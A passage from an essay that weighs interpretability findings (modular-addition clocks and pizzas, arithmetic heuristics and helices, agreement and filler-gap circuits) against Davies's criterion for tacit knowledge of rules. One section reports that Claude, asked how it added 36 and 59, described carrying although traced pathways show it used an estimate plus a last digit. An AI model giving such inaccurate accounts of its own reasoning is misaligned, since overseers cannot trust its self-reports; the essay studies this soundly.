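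Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose that explanations of neural networks should describe the causal mechanism and be falsifiable. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps closely match the network's activations at each layer. Explanatory faithfulness is the right requirement, because it excludes explanations that match only the network's outputs. But applying it requires an alignment map, which specifies which activations count as a step such as "the first letter is B". Which maps to allow is still an open question.

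However we restrict the maps, interchange interventions can't answer one of Davies's own questions, which is whether a speaker has a state that embodies the axiom for combining a name with a predicate. In the twenty-one-axiom theory, this axiom contributes to all hundred sentences in the same way. Any state that embodies it is presumably the same in every run, so swapping it between 'Fa' and 'Gb' changes nothing. To test for it, the experimenter has to change the network itself, as in Davies's test of revision.

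### What counts as one state

Even with a good map, an experimenter still has to decide when several pieces of a network make up one state. The table below shows three ways a network could process the 25 strings that begin with B, and how many of those strings it could no longer process if parts of the mechanism failed.

| How the network handles initial B | Strings lost if one part fails | Strings lost if both fail |
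|---|---|---|
| One state spread over two groups of units, both of them necessary | 25 | 25 |
| Two complete copies, either of them sufficient | 0 | 25 |
| One part for strings with A or E, another for the other three vowels | 10 or 15 | 25 |

A state spread over two groups of units meets Davies's criterion, since both groups take part every time. Two complete copies also meet it if both are active whenever the network reads a string with B, because the pair is then involved in all 25 cases. If each group handles different vowels, however, no state is involved in all 25. The network then has two narrower rules, and tacitly knows neither the rule for initial B nor 25 separate pronunciations.

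So the same parts have to be active in every case that the rule covers. This excludes the phrasebook learner, which uses a different memory for each of its ten sentences with 'a'. Davies's demand for identical patterns would also exclude networks whose patterns shift a little with context, such as the one where 'a' activates units 1, 2 and 3 in one sentence and 2, 3 and 4 in another. A sensible relaxation is to count patterns as similar enough if swapping them makes no difference to the rest of the system. If the pattern for 'a' from 'Fa' is put into a run on 'Ga', the output unit for John still receives a total of 3, so this network passes. In the phrasebook learner, swapping the memories would also swap the predicate, and 'Ga' would come out as meaning that John is bald.

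Recent work suggests that language models contain copies of the same mechanism as well as divisions between different ones. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, several pathways in a model write the same answer, each using a different part of the preceding text. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, reports that changing seven defensible choices in the analysis led to different circuits, which were not functionally interchangeable. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits for variants of one task can overlap little and do badly on each other's examples. It recommends sorting the examples into groups that the model seems to process alike, then looking for a circuit in each group. A search that assumes a single circuit can hide a division that would count against a common factor.

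Whether two answers share a cause also depends on the size of the components one counts. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of whole attention heads and perceptron blocks are consistent from one input to the next but largely the same for unrelated tasks, so at that scale nearly all of a model's answers share a cause. Circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but vary so much from input to input that hardly any two answers share one. The useful unit is probably somewhere in between, such as a direction or a small group of directions in a layer's activations, which is what alignment maps are used to find.

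### What a failed search shows

Suppose the score never rises much above 20 per cent, whichever swaps the experimenter tries. She might have looked in the wrong layer, or the network might encode first letters in a way her maps can't pick out. If the network has two copies of the first-letter state and she swaps only one, the other may keep the pronunciation unchanged.

In the experiment with four items, for example, Sutter and colleagues also tested a procedure that copies the first item and works out the answer from it. Its score stayed around 50 per cent with every kind of map, including the flexible ones. Yet further experiments indicated that the network did preserve the first item, and as Geiger, Harding and Icard point out, the researchers knew from their own theorem that suitable maps exist. The search failed because the maps they trained were not powerful enough. Failure with unlimited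 maps therefore reflects only the limits of the search, while failure with rotations shows at most that the network has no common factor of that form in the layers tested.

If a search fails, she can check the method by running it on a second network that she has built to use the fifteen rules. If it finds the first-letter state there, the method is less likely to be the reason it failed on the first network. But the best evidence that a network lacks a common factor is finding separate causes. If she can change or delete a state so that the network mispronounces 'BAM' but still reads the other 24 strings with B correctly, and can do the same for each of those strings, she has good reason to think that it reads as List does.

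## Evidence from arithmetic: one procedure or many partial ones

People can add 36 and 59 in different ways. One person remembers the answer, another adds 6 and 9, writes down 5 and carries 1 to the tens, and a third adds 36 and 60 and takes 1 away. They all get 95, and they would also agree on every other sum. But which steps two sums share depends on the method, so methods of addition are equivalent rule sets with different derivational structures. Unlike Evans's language, addition is a task that existing networks have learned.

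Under the carry rule, which most people learn at school, you add one to the tens if the last digits add up to ten or more. The rule applies to 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits. If a network tacitly knows this rule, a single inner state should help produce its answers to all the sums that need a carry, whatever their tens digits. One could test this by copying that state from 36 + 59 into the network while it works on 32 + 54, which needs no carry. The answer should change from 86 to 96.

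### Adding on a circle

The clearest results come from small networks that add modulo a number, which means starting again from 0 on reaching that number, as a clock does at 12. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a network built like a language model, but with a single block, to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. The network soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100 per cent, a delayed jump that researchers call "grokking".

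A list of the training sums could not answer the other 70 per cent, but several procedures could. The obvious one is to add as usual and subtract 113 if the result is 113 or more. Nanda's group found that the network used trigonometry instead. Its procedure is easier to follow on a clock face, where each hour takes up 30 degrees. For 9 + 5 it would go like this:

1. Turn each number into an angle, and represent the angle by its cosine and sine. The angle for 9 is 270 degrees, with cosine 0 and sine −1. The angle for 5 is 150 degrees, with cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5.
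2. Combine the angles with the identities cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b and sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b. The results are 0.5 and 0.87, the cosine and sine of 60 degrees.
3. Score every possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and 60 degrees. The answer "2" lies at exactly 60 degrees and gets the highest score, 1.

The network doesn't need to subtract 12, because 270 + 150 = 420 degrees is the same point on the circle as 60 degrees. But "2" scores 1, only slightly more than "1" and "3", which both score 0.87. The network therefore repeats the calculation on several circles, each with a different angle between consecutive numbers. On a circle where each hour takes up 150 degrees, "2" still scores 1, but "1" and "3" score −0.87. Adding the scores from the two circles gives "2" a total of 2, while the next-highest numbers, "0" and "4", get only 1.

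The real network used five such speeds, or frequencies. A formula built from them accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, the network did no better than chance. Removing all the other frequencies slightly improved its performance.

These results fit Davies's criterion well. What the network stores about 55 helps produce its answers to all 225 sums that contain 55, much as a speaker's state for 'a' helps her understand ten sentences. The same process combines the angles in all 12,769 sums, like the combining axiom in the twenty-one-axiom theory. The network can fairly be said to tacitly know a rule for adding angles. It does not tacitly know the rule "add, then subtract 113 if necessary", although its answers conform to that rule equally well. A network that used the subtraction rule would need different states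 for 126, the total of 55 + 71 before the subtraction, and 13, the total of 6 + 7, but on this network's circles they are the same point.

For part of its training, the network had both a list and a procedure. It first memorised the training sums, then formed the trigonometric mechanism, and finally lost the memorised answers because of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Its accuracy on new sums jumped only in this last phase, after the shared mechanism had formed. Someone who tested it on new sums shortly before the jump would have wrongly concluded that it had only a list.

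### Clocks, pizzas and a common template

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) calls this procedure the clock and reports another in similar networks, which it calls the pizza. Both begin by placing the two numbers on a circle. The clock then adds their angles, which requires multiplying sines and cosines, while the pizza finds the point halfway between the two numbers, inside the circle. On a clock face, 9 + 5 and 0 + 2 both give 2, but their halfway points lie in opposite directions from the centre, at 210 and 30 degrees. The halfway points of all pairs with a given sum fall on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify which pair of opposite slices contains the point. This takes an absolute value, which the network's units can compute more easily than a product. The method works poorly for numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their halfway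 point is close to the centre, where all the slices meet.

The mirror constraint gives no reason to credit clock and pizza networks with different theories of addition, because their answers share causes in the same pattern. In both, what the network stores about a number is used in every sum with that number, and one process combines the numbers in all the sums. The networks are more like two readers who both have Syst's fifteen letter-sound rules but apply them in a different order. A finer description can still distinguish them, using interventions. After the clock network combines its inputs, its state is the same for 9 + 5 and 0 + 2, whereas the pizza network has a different halfway point for each.

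In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clocks and pizzas are versions of one procedure, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets one find an answer from its remainders. For example, if an answer modulo 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7, it is one of 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves remainder 10 when divided by 13, it is one of 10, 23, 36 and so on, so it must be 10, the only number on both lists.

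This works for 91 because it is 7 × 13, but not for 113, which is prime. According to McCracken and colleagues, networks use an approximation instead. Each neuron adds support to a group of answers that lie close together on one of the circles, and the right answer gets the most support overall. They proved that the number of circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and they found this slow growth in clocks, pizzas and simpler networks.

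If they are right, all these networks tacitly know a more general rule, roughly "narrow down the answer with several overlapping groups". A clock network can meet Davies's criterion for both this rule and the trigonometric one. But the general rule excludes very little, since a collection of unrelated rules of thumb, each favouring some answers over others, would also fit it.

A mechanism may look like a collection of unrelated parts only because researchers describe it in the wrong terms. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks that multiply modulo a prime number do so by adding exponents on a circle. The exponent for each number is its discrete logarithm, the power to which a fixed base must be raised to get that number. Modulo 7 with base 3, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. The networks use only a few frequencies when described in terms of these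 logarithms, although they had seemed to use almost every frequency and follow no simple procedure when described in terms of the original numbers.

### Rules of thumb in language models

Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four of them (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". To find which components mattered, they replaced the activations of one component at a time with those from another prompt. In Llama3-8B, the components they found accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance, measured by its score for the right answer. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough.

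Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One activates for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even or falls within some range. For 226 − 68, several such neurons each add a little to the score for 158. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to such patterns and described the whole mechanism as a "bag of heuristics".

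They then switched off all the neurons for one pattern at a time, which is close to Evans's test of loss. Average accuracy, which had been 95 per cent, fell by 29 percentage points on problems that fitted the pattern and by less on other problems. The neurons for a pattern are therefore a shared cause of the answers to a group of problems. Even for these narrow groups, the neurons don't fully meet Davies's criterion, because some don't respond to every problem that fits their pattern.

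The patterns in these examples are ranges and remainders, which are not what the carry rule requires. This may be partly because all four models take in a number such as 226 as a single token, so they never receive its digits separately. Nikankin's group warn that models that take in one digit at a time might work differently. They also warn that they could only recognise patterns that people had thought of.

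### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a very different conclusion about some of the same models. They gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent right. They represented each number by its position on four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and along a straight line. A circle combined with a line makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring.

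The table shows what the circles contribute to 36 + 59, which could in principle have any answer from 0 to 198.

| Period of the circle | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum | Answers that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | All odd numbers |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | All multiples of 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | All numbers ending in 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | 95 and 195 |

The circle with period 100 is nearly enough to identify the correct answer, 95, and the straight line can distinguish 95 from 195. But neighbouring numbers are so close together on that circle that 94 and 96 would score 0.998, against 1 for 95. The circles with shorter periods separate these neighbours from 95.

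To check that GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a sum with the wrong first number. They then inserted a state for the right number, reconstructed from the helix alone. This raised the score for the right answer by 7.21 on average, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the model's actual state. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect. They also found that the perceptrons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

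The circle with period 10 does part of the school method, since it gives the last digit of the sum from the last digits of the two numbers. But the procedure involves no carrying, because the tens digit comes from the circle with period 100, which uses each number as a whole rather than its separate digits. If GPT-J works this way, it tacitly knows a rule that covers all the sums, but does not tacitly know the carry rule.

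Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find the trigonometric calculation that is supposed to turn the helices for 36 and 59 into the helix for 95. This leaves open the possibility that many separate rules of thumb produce results on a common helix. The helix for the sum also mattered less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the clock may be only one of several methods a model uses.

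The two studies may even be describing the same neurons. A neuron that activates for sums ending in 5 implements a rule of thumb in Nikankin's terms, but it could also be part of a mechanism that finds the right point on the circle with period 10.

### One mechanism for sums, months and hours

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to finding that mechanism. The study tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February, rather than going round a circle of twelve months, as one might expect from the small networks.

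Feucht's group showed this with interchange interventions. They took the model's state from a question about months and inserted it while the model was working on an ordinary sum. For six months after August, they expected the model to answer 14. It gave the expected number in over 60 per cent of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and it never answered with a month. The swap also worked in reverse: the state from 6 + 8, inserted into a question about months, made the model answer "February". Swaps of this kind succeeded at least 40 per cent of the time for months, weekdays and hours.

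An experiment by Feucht and colleagues shows which of two equivalent rule sets Llama uses. Some questions have the answer March because the total is 3, and others because it is 15. When the researchers inserted the states for these two kinds of question into ordinary sums, the model gave different numbers. So Llama has separate states for 3 and 15, while the small network has no separate states for 13 and 126. Both systems add modulo a number, but the small network tacitly knows a rule for adding angles on circles that fit its modulus, and Llama tacitly knows a rule for ordinary addition followed by a rule for converting the total. By looking at causes, researchers found a fact of the matter about which rules each system knows, though Quine doubted that there was one in such cases.

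The swaps also explain some of the model's mistakes. When it gave the wrong month, its state still yielded the right total in 63 per cent of swaps. Asked which month comes twenty months after October, for example, it could reach 30 but fail to convert it into June. A test of its answers alone would have counted such a mistake against its ability to add.

Feucht and colleagues traced much of the computation to 28 neurons in layer 18's perceptron, about 0.2 per cent of its total. Switching them off reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the perceptron's other neurons reduced it only to 86 per cent. There are too few of these 28 neurons for each of the 10,000 sums to have its own, so most of them must contribute to a great many answers.

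The neurons form groups, one for each period. In the group for odd and even, for instance, one neuron responds when an even and an odd number make an odd total, and the other responds when two even numbers make an even total. Individual neurons look like Nikankin's rules of thumb, but the outputs of a whole group add up to the right position on its circle. The rule for addition therefore corresponds to the groups, not to single neurons. The most active neurons in a group still vary from sum to sum, so by Davies's strict standard the claim that Llama knows this rule is only approximately true.

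Feucht's group studied Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, and does not assume that other models have the same mechanism. The group also did not investigate how the model converts totals into months. According to *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), a unified account of how language models do arithmetic is still an open problem.

### Claude's calculation and Claude's explanation

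In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, describe two parallel pathways. One estimates the answer at around 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Claude does not need to carry, because the estimate takes the whole numbers into account. The estimate only has to be within five of the right answer.

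However, when the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Claude evidently knows the carry rule explicitly but did not use it in this calculation, just as List remembers letter sounds from school but does not use them.

It is harder to determine which rules Claude does know tacitly. The last-digit pathway might serve all 81 sums in which a two-digit number ending in 6 comes before one ending in 9. There could be a separate pathway for every pair of last digits, or one mechanism for all of them. Tracing a single prompt can't settle this, because it can't show whether different sums have a common factor. These findings also concern answers a model gives straight away. If a model writes out its working, it can put the carried 1 into the text and read it back, and then the carry does help cause the answer.

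### Combining unlike mechanisms

Of the two skull networks that Kumar and colleagues compared, the one that people bred comes close to knowing the rule that the two halves mirror each other, while the one that learned by ordinary training mostly just conforms to it. Kumar and colleagues suspect that ordinary training often leads to this kind of fractured organisation, with many partial mechanisms instead of one shared mechanism.

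The copy of the skull shows that training can leave a network with many partial causes, but training doesn't always do so. Ordinary training gave the networks that add modulo 113 a shared mechanism. Weight decay helped by penalising the weights needed to store thousands of memorised answers, and Nanda and colleagues found that grokking did not occur without weight decay or some similar pressure.

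Large language models seem to contain both kinds of organisation. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms, from memorised text through crude shortcuts to general procedures. These run in parallel with little central control, and worse mechanisms can override a good one. In one example, researchers found a mechanism that correctly identifies valid arguments from their form alone. The model was still less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being "vegetations" than one about apples being fruits, because other mechanisms responded to how plausible the statements were.

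Queloz and Beckmann (2026) warn against concluding that a model lacks understanding because it relies on a rule of thumb. Claude's rough estimate is useless by itself but reliable when combined with the last digit. They also warn against assuming that understanding must always come from the same mechanism. On their account, a model understands a subject if its answers come from sound mechanisms, meaning ones that reflect how the subject is organised.

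Davies can accept the first point. If the same two pathways take part in every sum, the pair is a causal common factor, however crude each pathway is. He can't accept the second as an account of tacit knowledge, because his criterion rules out a mechanism that varies from case to case. The disagreement is less serious than it looks, since Queloz and Beckmann want to know when to trust a model's answers. Someone could reasonably trust the phrasebook learner on all hundred of her sentences even though she doesn't know the twenty axioms.

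### Tacit knowledge as a matter of degree

If models combine mechanisms in this way, asking whether a model knows a rule will often have no good yes-or-no answer. Davies already allowed that a claim of tacit knowledge can be approximately true, but he gave no scale for the approximation, whereas Queloz and Beckmann offer two. The *depth* of a model's understanding depends on how accurate and general its mechanisms are, and its *hold* depends on how reliably the right mechanisms activate and determine the answer.

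For tacit knowledge, it seems better to measure two slightly different things. *Coverage* is the proportion of cases under the rule in which the same mechanism is at work, which interchange interventions can estimate. *Influence* is how far the answer depends on the mechanism in those cases. It can be estimated by removing only the mechanism, and then by removing everything except the mechanism.

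A single number would hide the difference between coverage and influence. Suppose one mechanism contributes a tenth of the score for the right answer in every sum, while another completely determines the answers to a tenth of the sums and plays no part in the rest. Multiplying coverage by influence gives 0.1 for both, but the first is a weak common factor for addition in general, while the second is a strong one for a narrower rule. We don't need degrees to describe the second case, because we can say that the network knows the narrower rule.

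Llama's accuracy falls by 71 percentage points without the 28 neurons, so their influence is large. Keeping only these neurons in layer 18 lowers accuracy by 9 points, mostly on sums of two large numbers, so their coverage is probably lower there. Llama might know the rule less well for large numbers, but Feucht and colleagues suspect that their selection missed some neurons with long periods. If so, the lower coverage comes from an incomplete selection of neurons.

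Removing a mechanism can also make it look less important than it is. Queloz and Beckmann describe an attention head in GPT-2 Small that copies a name into the answer. If researchers suppress that head, others in later layers take over. The head may therefore have contributed most to the answer, even though the model can still produce it without that head.

Davies's test of revision avoids some of these problems and can compare several rules at once. Suppose an experimenter retrains a model until it answers 105 to 36 + 59. If the model had stored that sum separately, its other answers should stay the same. If it used the carry rule and now carries 2, its answers to all the sums that need a carry should be ten too high. If it combined an estimate with a last digit, the error should spread to sums of about the same size, whether or not they need a carry. The experimenter can count how many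 answers change in each group. Retraining may add a new mechanism instead of altering the old one, so she would have to repeat the test with different sums and retraining methods. But she would not need to choose a minimum score for knowledge, because Evans asked which of several theories is true of a speaker, and finding the one that fits best is enough to answer that.

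## Evidence from grammar: whether one mechanism serves many constructions

Chomsky's claim about tacit knowledge concerned the rules of grammar, and such rules often cover sentences that look quite different. In English, a present-tense verb agrees in number with its subject, whether the subject is right next to the verb ("The keys are") or separated from it by a prepositional phrase ("The keys to the cabinet are") or a relative clause ("The keys that the man lost are"). If a language model tacitly knows this rule, a single internal cause should help produce the verb in all three constructions.

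Correct verbs are weak evidence for such a cause. Copying the number of the nearest noun often gives the right verb. Sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are" exclude that shortcut, but a model that gets them right may be copying the number of the first noun. Or it may have a separate rule for each construction, such as using the noun before the preposition when there is a prepositional phrase, and the noun before "that" when there is a relative clause. If the list of constructions is complete, these rules always give the same verbs as the single rule, so the two grammars are equivalent, much like the list theory and the twenty-axiom theory.

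Some findings give reason to suspect a list. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) notes that models struggle with agreement in complex structures and suggests that they may rely on specific patterns or surface shortcuts. Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau found in *Does BERT really agree?* (2022) that when a distracting noun was present, the language model BERT's success depended on the particular words in the sentence. A rule that mentions only subjects and verbs would not have this effect. But people make mistakes in such sentences too, so these may be performance errors.

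### Erasing number and tracing agreement

The first causal studies looked for the states that carry number. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, asked whether BERT uses the number information that probes can find in it. They hid the verb in sentences from Wikipedia, had BERT choose between its singular and plural forms, and then tried to make BERT forget number:

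1. They trained a linear probe to tell singular from plural in BERT's states. The probe reads number along some direction *θ*.
2. They removed that direction from each state *r*, which leaves *r* − (*θ*ᵀ*r* / ‖*θ*‖²)*θ*.
3. They trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated the process until no linear probe could read the number.

BERT then chose the wrong verb more often, so it had been using this information. Erasing the noun's number increased errors only up to layer 8 of BERT's 12 layers, and erasing number at the verb's position increased them only after layer 9, which suggests that the information had moved from the noun to the verb's position by then. BERT also encoded number along different directions for nouns and verbs. Removing the verbs' directions from a noun did not increase errors, and neither did removing the nouns' directions at the verb's position.

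A single agreement rule could link separate codes for nouns and verbs. But erasure can't show that there is only one link, because it removes every direction along which a probe can read grammatical number. If BERT had one code for subjects with prepositional phrases and another for subjects with relative clauses, erasure would remove both.

Two other studies separated the constructions. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, found two distinct mechanisms for agreement, depending on the structure of the sentence. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, looked at the small model Pythia-70M in more detail. They used sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features that people can interpret more easily than single neurons.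 They then identified the features that affected the verb in four kinds of sentence:

- nothing in between: "The parents ..."
- within a relative clause: "The athlete that the managers ..."
- across a relative clause: "The athlete that the managers like ..."
- across a prepositional phrase: "The secretaries near the cars ..."

The last two kinds of sentence shared many features. In the sentences with relative clauses, some features detected the number of the main subject. Others detected the start of the phrase or clause that modifies the subject and helped carry the number to the end of that modifier. The first two kinds, where the verb comes straight after its subject, had less in common with the last two.

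Pythia-70M therefore seems to have a common factor for agreement at a distance, which is a narrower set of constructions than the linguist's rule covers. The evidence is thin, however, because the circuit that Marks and colleagues studied for relative clauses accounted for only 21 per cent of the model's performance. They used a circuit of 86 components to keep the features few enough to inspect.

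### Eighteen neurons and one attention head

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found a much more complete circuit in the larger model Pythia-1B. They started from pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". The circuit consists of ten neurons active at the subject, one attention head in layer 13 that carries the subject's grammatical number to the end of the phrase, and eight neurons there that raise or lower the probability of particular verb forms.

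They measured the model's preference as the logarithm of the ratio of the right verb's probability to the wrong verb's. It averaged 3.48, which makes the right verb about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. They then performed an interchange intervention, replacing the circuit's activations with those from the partner sentence. If the circuit alone determined the preference, it should have gone from 3.48 to −3.48. It went to −2.29, 83 per cent of the way. Replacing the circuit's activations with their averages removed 78 per cent of the preference.

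The researchers had chosen the circuit using only sentences with prepositional phrases, but it worked about as well for others:

| What comes between subject and verb | Preference removed by averaging the circuit (%) | Change achieved by swapping it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | 78 | 83 |
| Relative clause with a gap for its subject | 86 | 89 |
| Relative clause with a gap for its object | 76 | 80 |
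| Nothing | 67 | 78 |
| Various (sentences from Wikipedia) | 73 | 82 |

The researchers also swapped activations between constructions. When they took the circuit's activations from a sentence with a relative clause and inserted them into one with a prepositional phrase, the verb changed at least as readily as when both sentences had prepositional phrases (95 to 97 per cent, against 84). There would be no reason to expect this if the model had a separate rule for each construction. Activations were less effective, at 53 to 59 per cent, when they came from sentences where the subject comes immediately before the verb, so that the model doesn't have to keep track of the subject's number across other words.

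By Davies's criterion, Pythia-1B has a common factor for agreement in all four constructions, although other parts of the model also contribute. But this common factor covers fewer cases than the linguist's rule. When the researchers put an adverb after "cabinet", the swap achieved only 42 per cent of the expected change, and on average the model still gave the original verb a higher probability. They suggest that the last eight neurons may work only directly after a noun. The neurons at the subject may be the same with or without the adverb. If so, the model would have one way of registering number and at least two ways of applying it to the verb.

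The circuit also bears on the choice between two equivalent rules. One has a clause for each number, giving singular subjects singular verbs and plural subjects plural verbs. The other treats the singular as the default, using a plural verb if the subject is plural and a singular verb otherwise. The ten neurons at the subject respond strongly to plural nouns, but about as weakly to singular nouns as to words that aren't nouns, which fits the default rule. At the end of the phrase, however, some neurons respond only after singular subjects, so the singular verb has its own cause there. Neither rule fits the whole circuit, which also leaves out the model's first layer, where the model may determine the noun's number.

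Yao and colleagues also tracked agreement through training. The model got 99 per cent of their test pairs right after 2,000 training steps and 94.8 per cent after all 143,000. Meanwhile, the number of subject neurons needed for half of the effect fell from about 555 to 31, and the main heads carrying number changed from two in layer 15 to the one in layer 13. The model's answers barely reflected this reorganisation. It is unclear whether the model came to know a more general rule in the process, because the researchers tested transfer between constructions only on the final circuit.

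### Fillers and gaps

Agreement sentences all have a subject and a verb in common, so a shared rule would be more surprising for questions, relative clauses and other constructions in which a phrase appears in one place but belongs in another. In "I wonder what the lion ate", "what" is the object of "ate", though objects normally follow the verb. Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty place after "ate" the gap. Many linguistic theories treat all these constructions as one kind of dependency, but a grammar with a separate rule for each could allow the same sentences.

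Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, used seven constructions to test which kind of grammar better describes how Pythia models work internally. The last column shows how often each construction occurs in 16,622 sentences from the web.

| Construction | Example | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked ... | 504 |
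| Question after "know" | I know who the man liked | 308 (with the next row) |
| Question after "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked | |
| Direct question | Who did the man like? | 82 |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked | 20 |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked was ... | 6 |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked | 6 |

Each sentence had a partner without a gap. "I know who the man liked" can stop there, so a full stop should follow. "I know that the man liked" still needs an object, such as "him". The researchers used distributed alignment search to find a single direction *a* in the model's activations that distinguishes the two. If *b* is the model's state during the sentence without a gap and *s* its state during the sentence with one, the swap produces the state

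> b + (s·a − b·a)a

The swap changes only the state's component along *a*. If it works, the model predicts a full stop after "I know that the man liked", as though the sentence had a gap.

To test whether the constructions share a mechanism, the researchers found *a* using six of them and tried it on the seventh. One control was subject-verb agreement, which involves a similar distance but no gap. The other compared verbs that need an object, such as "liked", with verbs that don't, such as "ran", so the model again had to choose between "him" and a full stop, but for a different reason. In single-clause sentences, the swap had a significantly larger effect on the left-out construction than on either control, wherever in the sentence they made it.

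The size of the effect depended on the place and on whether the filler was a person ("who") or a thing ("what"). The estimates below follow from the coefficients of a regression that Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald fitted to their results for Pythia-1.4B. Each is the logarithmic effect of the swap as a percentage of its effect on the constructions and type of filler used to find *a*.

| Word at which the swap was made | New construction, same type of filler (%) | Same constructions, other type of filler (%) | New construction and other type of filler (%) |
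|---|---|---|---|
| The filler ("who") | 49 | 29 | 13 |
| "the" | 62 | 64 | 46 |
| The noun ("man") | 65 | 53 | 32 |
| The verb ("liked") | 94 | 61 | 59 |

At the filler, only about half of the effect carries over to a new construction. By the verb, almost all of it does, and the remaining difference is not statistically significant. The model seems to process the start of a question partly differently from the start of a cleft, but to reach much the same state when it predicts whether the verb needs an object. This supports a grammar with several rules for recognising fillers and one rule for what happens at the gap, rather than seven unrelated rules. The control with the same continuations matters because, without it, the final choice between a full stop and "him" could explain the high figure at the verb.

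Changing "who" to "what" weakened the effect at the verb more than changing the construction did. No standard rule for gaps in English distinguishes people from things, so on this evidence the common factor again applies to a narrower range of cases than the linguist's rule. The test may exaggerate the difference, though, because the sentences whose filler was a thing also had different verbs, such as "built", and "it" in place of "him". A direction fitted to make "him" less likely could fail to do the same for "it" even if the model treats both gaps alike.

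The researchers then found a direction for each construction separately and compared how well it transferred to the others. Directions from other constructions tended to transfer better to rare constructions than to frequent ones. Directions from frequent constructions also tended to transfer better than those from rare ones, though this trend was weaker. The researchers suggest that a model sees common constructions often enough to develop good mechanisms for them, and uses these for rare ones too. Two constructions were exceptions to these trends. The direction for relative clauses, the most common construction, transferred poorly to the others, and little transferred to topicalization even though it is among the rarest.

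Surface form helps to explain both exceptions. The effect carried over better between constructions with the same type of filler, the same word order, the same kind of phrase above them (a relative clause depends on a noun, while the question in "I know who left" depends on a verb) and the same reason for moving the filler to the front. Relative clauses share few of these features with the rare constructions, and topicalization is the only construction whose filler is a whole phrase like "the boy". This account is plausible, but with only seven constructions it would be easy to find a difference to fit any exception.

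Mechanisms that worked across one clause also transferred poorly to two, as in "who the nurse said that the man liked". Their effect was strong for the first few words, which are the same in both kinds of sentence, but dropped at "said", then recovered enough to exceed the controls at the last verb. A linguist's rule would allow any number of clauses between filler and gap.

Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald ask how causally systematic a behaviour must be to count as rule-like, and note that grammatical categories may be fuzzy in people too. If tacit knowledge comes in degrees, the model can partly know a general rule about gaps and more fully know narrower rules about particular fillers.

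### Checking the heads as well as the states

In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) identify two weaknesses in this method. First, different attention heads might produce similar states in different constructions, so the states would match without a shared mechanism. Second, a learned direction may be specific to the words and templates used to find it. They confirmed the second weakness on Pythia-1B, where directions found by distributed alignment search worked on new sentences of the same kind but failed when both the vocabulary and the template changed.

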